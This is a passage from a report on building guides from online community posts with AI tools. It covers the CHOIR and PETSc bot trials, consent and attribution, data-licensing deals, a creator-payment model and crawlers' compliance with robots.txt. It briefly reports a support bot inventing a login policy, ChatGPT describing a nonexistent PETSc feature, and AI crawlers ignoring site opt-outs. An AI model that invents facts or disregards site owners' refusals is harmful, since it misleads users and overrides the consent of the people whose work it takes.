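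If Kahn decides that copyright law overrides Reddit's claims, platforms will lose one way of suing scrapers, and their members will still have no new way to refuse. Members in the United States would still own the copyright in their posts, but the posts are hardly worth suing over. Members in Europe could also object under the GDPR, but only if they found out that someone had used their posts.

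## Which arrangements protect the source while the guide is built?

Since the law gives forum members little practical say over a guide, most of their protection has to come from how people build it. A compiler can let members decide what goes in, credit them, pay for their posts or respect a refusal. These options address different harms and burden different people, and researchers have tested hardly any of them on a working community.

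### CHOIR in four research labs

CHOIR, Lee and colleagues' handbook bot for research labs, uses messages that members pick, and a manager must approve each edit. In the original design, the bot also stores the chosen messages in the handbook's revision history. If someone later proposes moving a deadline, the bot can show who set the old one and what they said at the time. These messages stay attached to the edit however often the wording changes, unlike AutoDoc's links to posts.

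Lee and colleagues later tested a version of the bot that sent OpenAI's model only the messages addressed to the bot and, when a member asked it to save something, the ten latest messages. The bot replaced names with pseudonyms before sending anything. Another member could still pass on a remark that its author never meant to save, but nobody copied the whole chat, whereas the Banodoco compilers did.

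The trial ran for a month in the summer of 2025, with four lab directors and 18 students. They asked the bot 107 questions, and it answered 45 of them (42%) from the labs' documents. For the rest, it was instructed to say that the documents didn't contain the answer and point to related passages. The directors changed the documents 38 times, mostly without the bot's help.

| Lab | Edits through CHOIR | Edits made directly |
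|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (run by one of the researchers) | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 27 |

Outside the researchers' own lab, CHOIR produced five edits in a month. In Lab 1, the bot was more useful for revealing gaps in the handbook than for filling them. The director found it easier to open the files himself, but his students asked the bot questions in a public channel, so he could see what was missing, and he made more changes than anyone else.

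In the other three labs, students mostly asked in private, some because they feared asking a "dumb" question. Across all four labs, students shared only 11 of their 95 questions with colleagues, six of them anonymously. Two directors wondered whether anyone was using the bot. Readers of a public guide who don't find an answer also usually leave without telling anyone, so its compiler doesn't learn what they were looking for.

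Only three students proposed edits, five in all. One corrected a wrong course code, the kind of error a manager might miss. Other students held back because they worried a mistake might stay in the handbook and mislead everyone, even though a director would check each edit first. The experts in Ackerman's 1994 study similarly feared looking careless in writing. In earlier interviews, some professors wanted to keep answering repeated questions themselves, because a question about working hours, for example, gave them a chance to find out why the student was asking.

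The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the labs documented more than they would have anyway. Everyone the researchers asked wanted to keep CHOIR, but their labs had volunteered to try it.

Checking each edit is manageable in a group of five or six people. Extraction at Banodoco produced about one item for every ten messages, so a million messages would yield around 100,000 items. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take more than 800 hours. Letting members pick the messages avoids most of that work, but the guide will lack anything nobody thought to save.

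### Vetting replies at PETSc

PETSc is a library of mathematical routines for scientific computing. Its developers have answered users' questions for over thirty years, and in May 2025 they had more than 300 messages to deal with. *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* (Smith, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bot that drafts replies for the developers. A program copies each email from the public mailing list into a private Discord channel, where a developer can ask the bot for a draft and then send it, discard it or tell the bot how to revise it. Each reply goes out under the name of the developer who sends it, which gives that person a good reason to read it first.

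The developers were cautious because a software company's support bot had recently invented a login policy, and customers had cancelled their accounts over it. The developers had also asked ChatGPT about "KSPBurb", a PETSc feature that doesn't exist, and received a confident description of it.

Smith and colleagues then tested a model that could search PETSc's documentation. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which method had produced each one. On 37 questions about one family of routines, the best version earned the top score 33 times and the next-best score four times. This is a good result, but the model searched official documentation rather than twenty years of emails, so the test doesn't show how well it would do with members' own posts.

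The paper doesn't show that vetting works, either. When it appeared in mid-2025, the bot was still in private testing and the developers hadn't sent any drafted replies to the mailing list. Users could also message the bot directly and get answers that no developer had checked.

The developers do the vetting, and they would otherwise have written the replies themselves, so vetting could easily save them time. Vetting a guide is less likely to do so, because much of it answers questions that nobody has asked yet. Using a second model to vet, as Shipley did, takes less of people's time, but then no named person vouches for the result.

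### Asking members first

Some tools require consent before copying anything. CommunityOne, which makes software for Discord servers, offers a feature that syncs knowledge from chat into a database. An administrator chooses the channels, members and topics, and the company requires explicit consent from the members concerned. Its announcement includes no figures on how many agree.

A general request may get few replies, as Hudson and Bruckman's did. But on a server like Banodoco, where a handful of members write much of the useful material, a few personal requests could cover much of it. A compiler could reasonably ask the most active members individually and give everyone else a notice and an easy way to opt out.

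A guide can become less accurate when only some members consent to the use of their posts. If one member recommends a setting, another replies that it damages the hardware, and only the first consents, the guide will contain the recommendation without the warning. It would be safer to leave out the whole exchange.

A community can also refuse as a group. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a trial of AI-written summaries above some Wikipedia articles, and paused it within days after editors objected. Reddit's health moderators did not have the same success with Reddit Answers. Wikipedia's editors have an established place to object and a Foundation that depends on them, but few Discord servers have anything comparable.

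### Do names and links send readers back?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether naming authors in a guide, or linking to their threads, keeps them contributing. The closest evidence is about other kinds of recognition. Wachs and colleagues, who ran the upvote experiment, also cite earlier research in which awards that Reddit users paid to give one another increased contributions. But unlike someone who receives an award, a member named in a guide may never find out. A short message such as "your fix is now in the guide" would take little effort and might matter more than the name.

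The evidence on links is mostly discouraging. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. At that rate, a guide with 3,000 visits a month would send about 30 visits back to the forum. A guide's readers might click more often, because someone about to change a setting has a reason to check it first. More hopefully, Zhang and colleagues found that Google's summaries increased commenting on Reddit, but they couldn't separate the effect of links from the effect of seeing Reddit's name more often.

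*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that open in stages, so a reader can see the supporting passage and then the evidence behind that passage without leaving the answer. In a lab study, participants used every stage and wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims. Such citations would make errors in a guide easier to find, but they might also reduce visits to the source, because readers could see the evidence without opening the thread.

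A compiler could test the effect of attribution by printing names and links for a random half of the tips in a guide, then comparing the two halves on how often readers visit the original threads and how much the tips' authors post. Authors would need the option of staying anonymous, particularly on a patients' forum.

### Who gets paid for the posts?

Several large communities' owners now sell access to AI companies, and the members who wrote the posts don't receive a share.

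| Community | Known buyers | Known terms | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google, OpenAI | Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year | Reddit |
| Stack Overflow | Google, OpenAI | Undisclosed prices, with attribution in ChatGPT | Stack Overflow, which the investment company Prosus owns |
| Wikipedia | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Perplexity | Undisclosed prices for fast, high-volume access | The Wikimedia Foundation |

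When Reddit went public in 2024, it disclosed data contracts worth $203 million in total over two to three years. That is small compared with its advertising business. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports revenue of $805 million in one quarter and 130 million daily users. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, which is about 2% of annual revenue at that rate, or about 46 cents per daily user.

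The money from an AI deal may not make up for lost readers. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covered reports that Reddit wouldn't extend the agreement. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* described this only as a possibility, and said the motive was to stop Google from turning discussions into answers that people read without leaving Google. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has also publicly criticised Google's AI summaries, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026). Reddit was by then much larger and better known than when Google's summaries were new, so it may have had less to gain from them than the small communities in Zhang and colleagues' study.

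Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, sells convenient access to Wikipedia's text, which anyone may already reuse under its licence. Customers get the articles in bulk and a stream of updates, at what the Foundation calls "a volume and speed designed specifically for their needs", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Wikipedia Monetizes AI Access as Big Tech Scales Data Use*. They then have less reason to send crawlers, which can reduce the Foundation's server costs. Wikimedia Enterprise says it has become profitable. According to Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026), its income and donations both support contributors and infrastructure, so editors benefit indirectly.

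The administrator of a Discord server can't easily copy either model, because they don't control the rights to members' messages or access to them. An outsider who profits from a guide could still pay for the server's software or fund a member's project. That would compensate the community without putting a price on each answer.

### How payment can cost creators their customers

Paying individual contributors can increase their displacement by AI, even though it seems fairer. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, show this with a mathematical model of a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated work, like a stock photo site.

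The platform has two creators, one better than the other, at opposite ends of a line. Customers are spread evenly along it according to taste, and the further they are from a creator, the less that creator's work suits them. The AI can match any customer's taste exactly. If it trains on both creators, the quality of its work is

AI quality = untrained quality + ½ × (better creator's quality + weaker creator's quality)

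The platform sets one price for the two creators' work and another for the AI's. Each creator gets a fixed share of their own sales and bears a cost for staying on the platform. If they leave, the platform loses their work as training data.

Luo and colleagues compare two regimes. In one, creators must allow training in order to sell on the platform, and get nothing extra for it. They cite Reddit as a platform that makes training rights a condition of taking part. In the other, creators can opt out, and those who allow training divide a share of the AI revenue equally. The table uses the values from the paper's charts: qualities of 0.7 and 0.4, an untrained AI of quality zero, a 30% share for creators, and a cost of staying that is half the maximum the model allows.

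| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.275 | 0.351 | 0.625 |
| Price of AI work | – | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Customers who choose the better creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers who choose the weaker creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers who choose the AI | – | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Better creator's income per 100 customers | 3.5 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
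| Weaker creator's income per 100 customers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.6 |

The AI's quality and cost are the same whether or not creators are paid from AI revenue, but the platform's reason to protect their sales changes. Without payment, the weaker creator stays only if customers keep buying her work, so the platform has to keep its price low. Once AI revenue covers her costs, the platform can raise that price, push customers towards the AI and still keep her data. She loses all her customers but earns about fifteen times as much.

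Customers are worse off because creators' work costs more and the AI is priced at the most customers would pay. In this example, the platform also makes about 9% less profit when it pays creators, so it would do so only if the law required it.

The result reverses if writing prompts takes customers enough effort. With these values, the weaker creator regains some customers once avoiding that effort is worth more than about 0.36 to them, roughly two-thirds of the AI work's quality. At 0.55, nobody will pay for the AI and the market returns to where it began. If the platform pays creators according to how much their data improves the AI, a creator whose data adds very little may not earn enough to stay.

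The model fits forums only loosely. Members don't sell their answers, and many want readers or company, which the model leaves out. A photographer might gladly give up customers for a larger payment, but an expert whose posts only a machine reads might stop writing. Luo and colleagues also note that a platform with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect creators' sales. Most forums have such rights, so a departing member takes away only future posts. But the central warning still applies. A platform that can pay for a steady supply of posts has less need to keep people reading and replying to them.

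### Opt-outs, licence signals and paid crawling

A site can say in robots.txt that it refuses crawling, and many now do. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that AI companies had used for training. It found that within about a year, more than 28% of the most important, actively maintained sources in one widely used collection had been fully restricted.

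Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Duke University researchers changed the file on the university's sites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, which charges bots for access on publishers' behalf, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. Neither the study nor TollBit's figures include programs that pretend to be human visitors.

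Cloudflare ran a more direct test in August 2025. It set up new sites that barred all bots and then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages, while ChatGPT's crawler stopped when it read the file. Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account of how it had got the text. Cloudflare and TollBit both sell protection against crawlers, so they benefit from reports of poor compliance, but the Duke study also found problems with compliance.

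Two newer signals let a site state conditions as well as refuse, though neither forces anyone to comply. Really Simple Licensing, which Reddit and several publishers backed at its launch in September 2025, lets a site ask for a fee each time a crawler takes a page or a model uses it in an answer. CC signals, which Creative Commons proposed in June 2025, let whoever looks after a collection ask for credit, money or other support in return for its use. CC signals seem closer to what most hobby communities want.

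These signals all apply to a whole site or collection, so a member who disagrees with the site's owner can't use them. Bluesky, a social network, has proposed signals for individual users, with separate choices for AI training, archiving and bulk datasets. A similar setting on Discord would let a compiler's program skip the messages of anyone who had refused. For now, the people who run a Discord server can do little more than write a rule and hope that anyone who exports the chat reads it.

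Paid crawling adds enforcement. Cloudflare began testing such a service in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's servers reply with a "payment required" code and the site's price, and release the page only if the crawler's owner agrees to pay. The system still has to recognise disguised crawlers, but it doesn't depend on their owners complying voluntarily.

Charging per request could deter volunteers more than companies. At an assumed one cent per request, a full copy of Audio Science Review would cost $1,000 to $1,500, more than the model fees for compiling all of Banodoco's archive. A forum could avoid this by giving a free copy of its archive to its members, or to anyone who agrees to its conditions.

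### The Stack Overflow protest

Ben Humphreys, a games programmer, joined other Stack Overflow users in protesting the site's deal with OpenAI in May 2024 by trying to delete his highest-rated answers. The site doesn't let users delete popular accepted answers, so he replaced the text with a protest message. Ars Technica reported that month that moderators restored the answers within an hour and suspended his account for seven days.

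Stack Overflow had a legal right to keep the posts and a reasonable argument that removing good answers hurts everyone who needs them. The protest could do little to OpenAI because old copies of the site were already circulating widely. If it had succeeded, it would have hurt programmers looking for help more than the AI companies.

Two months later the company tried to restrict other people's use of the same text. It stopped posting its regular copies of the database to the Internet Archive, and asked people who downloaded them from the site to agree not to use them to train language models. It said that anyone who passed a copy on for training could lose access to future downloads. This was a weak barrier, because the share-alike licence lets recipients pass the text on anyway. It also gave no new choice to the users who had objected to OpenAI's access.

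The episode shows why people compiling a guide should set the rules for withdrawal before publishing it. Members who can have their names removed or their tips reworded have less reason to vandalise the original thread.

### How the arrangements compare

Most entries in this table are judgements, because only CHOIR has had a field trial with the people it was meant to serve. "Workload" means work for the source community, including running its servers.

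| Arrangement | Lost readers | Lost credit | Errors | Consent | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members choose messages and a manager approves edits | Little effect | Good, if the revision history keeps the messages | Catches what the manager recognises | Good for the person who saves a message, weaker for others in the conversation | Adds checking, too much for a large archive |
| Experts vet each reply | Little effect | Names the expert who sends it, but not necessarily the original authors | Probably good, but untested in use | No effect | Saves writing, adds checking |
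| The compiler asks members first | Little effect | Lets members choose whether to appear by name | Can remove a warning or correction | Strongest | Falls mostly on the compiler |
| Names and links in the guide | Small help at best | Strongest, if authors hear about it | Lets readers check | No effect, and can expose people | Very little |
| The platform sells access | Brings in money but not readers | Depends on the contract | No effect | Weak, since the platform decides | Can pay for servers and reduce crawling |
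| The platform pays contributors | Could make it worse | Offers money instead | No effect | Good if members can opt out | Adds some administration |
| Opt-outs and licence signals | Help only if crawlers comply | Can ask for it | No effect | Usually the site owner's choice | Very little |
| Paid crawling | Helps against outsiders | No effect | No effect | The site owner's choice | Reduces the load from crawlers |
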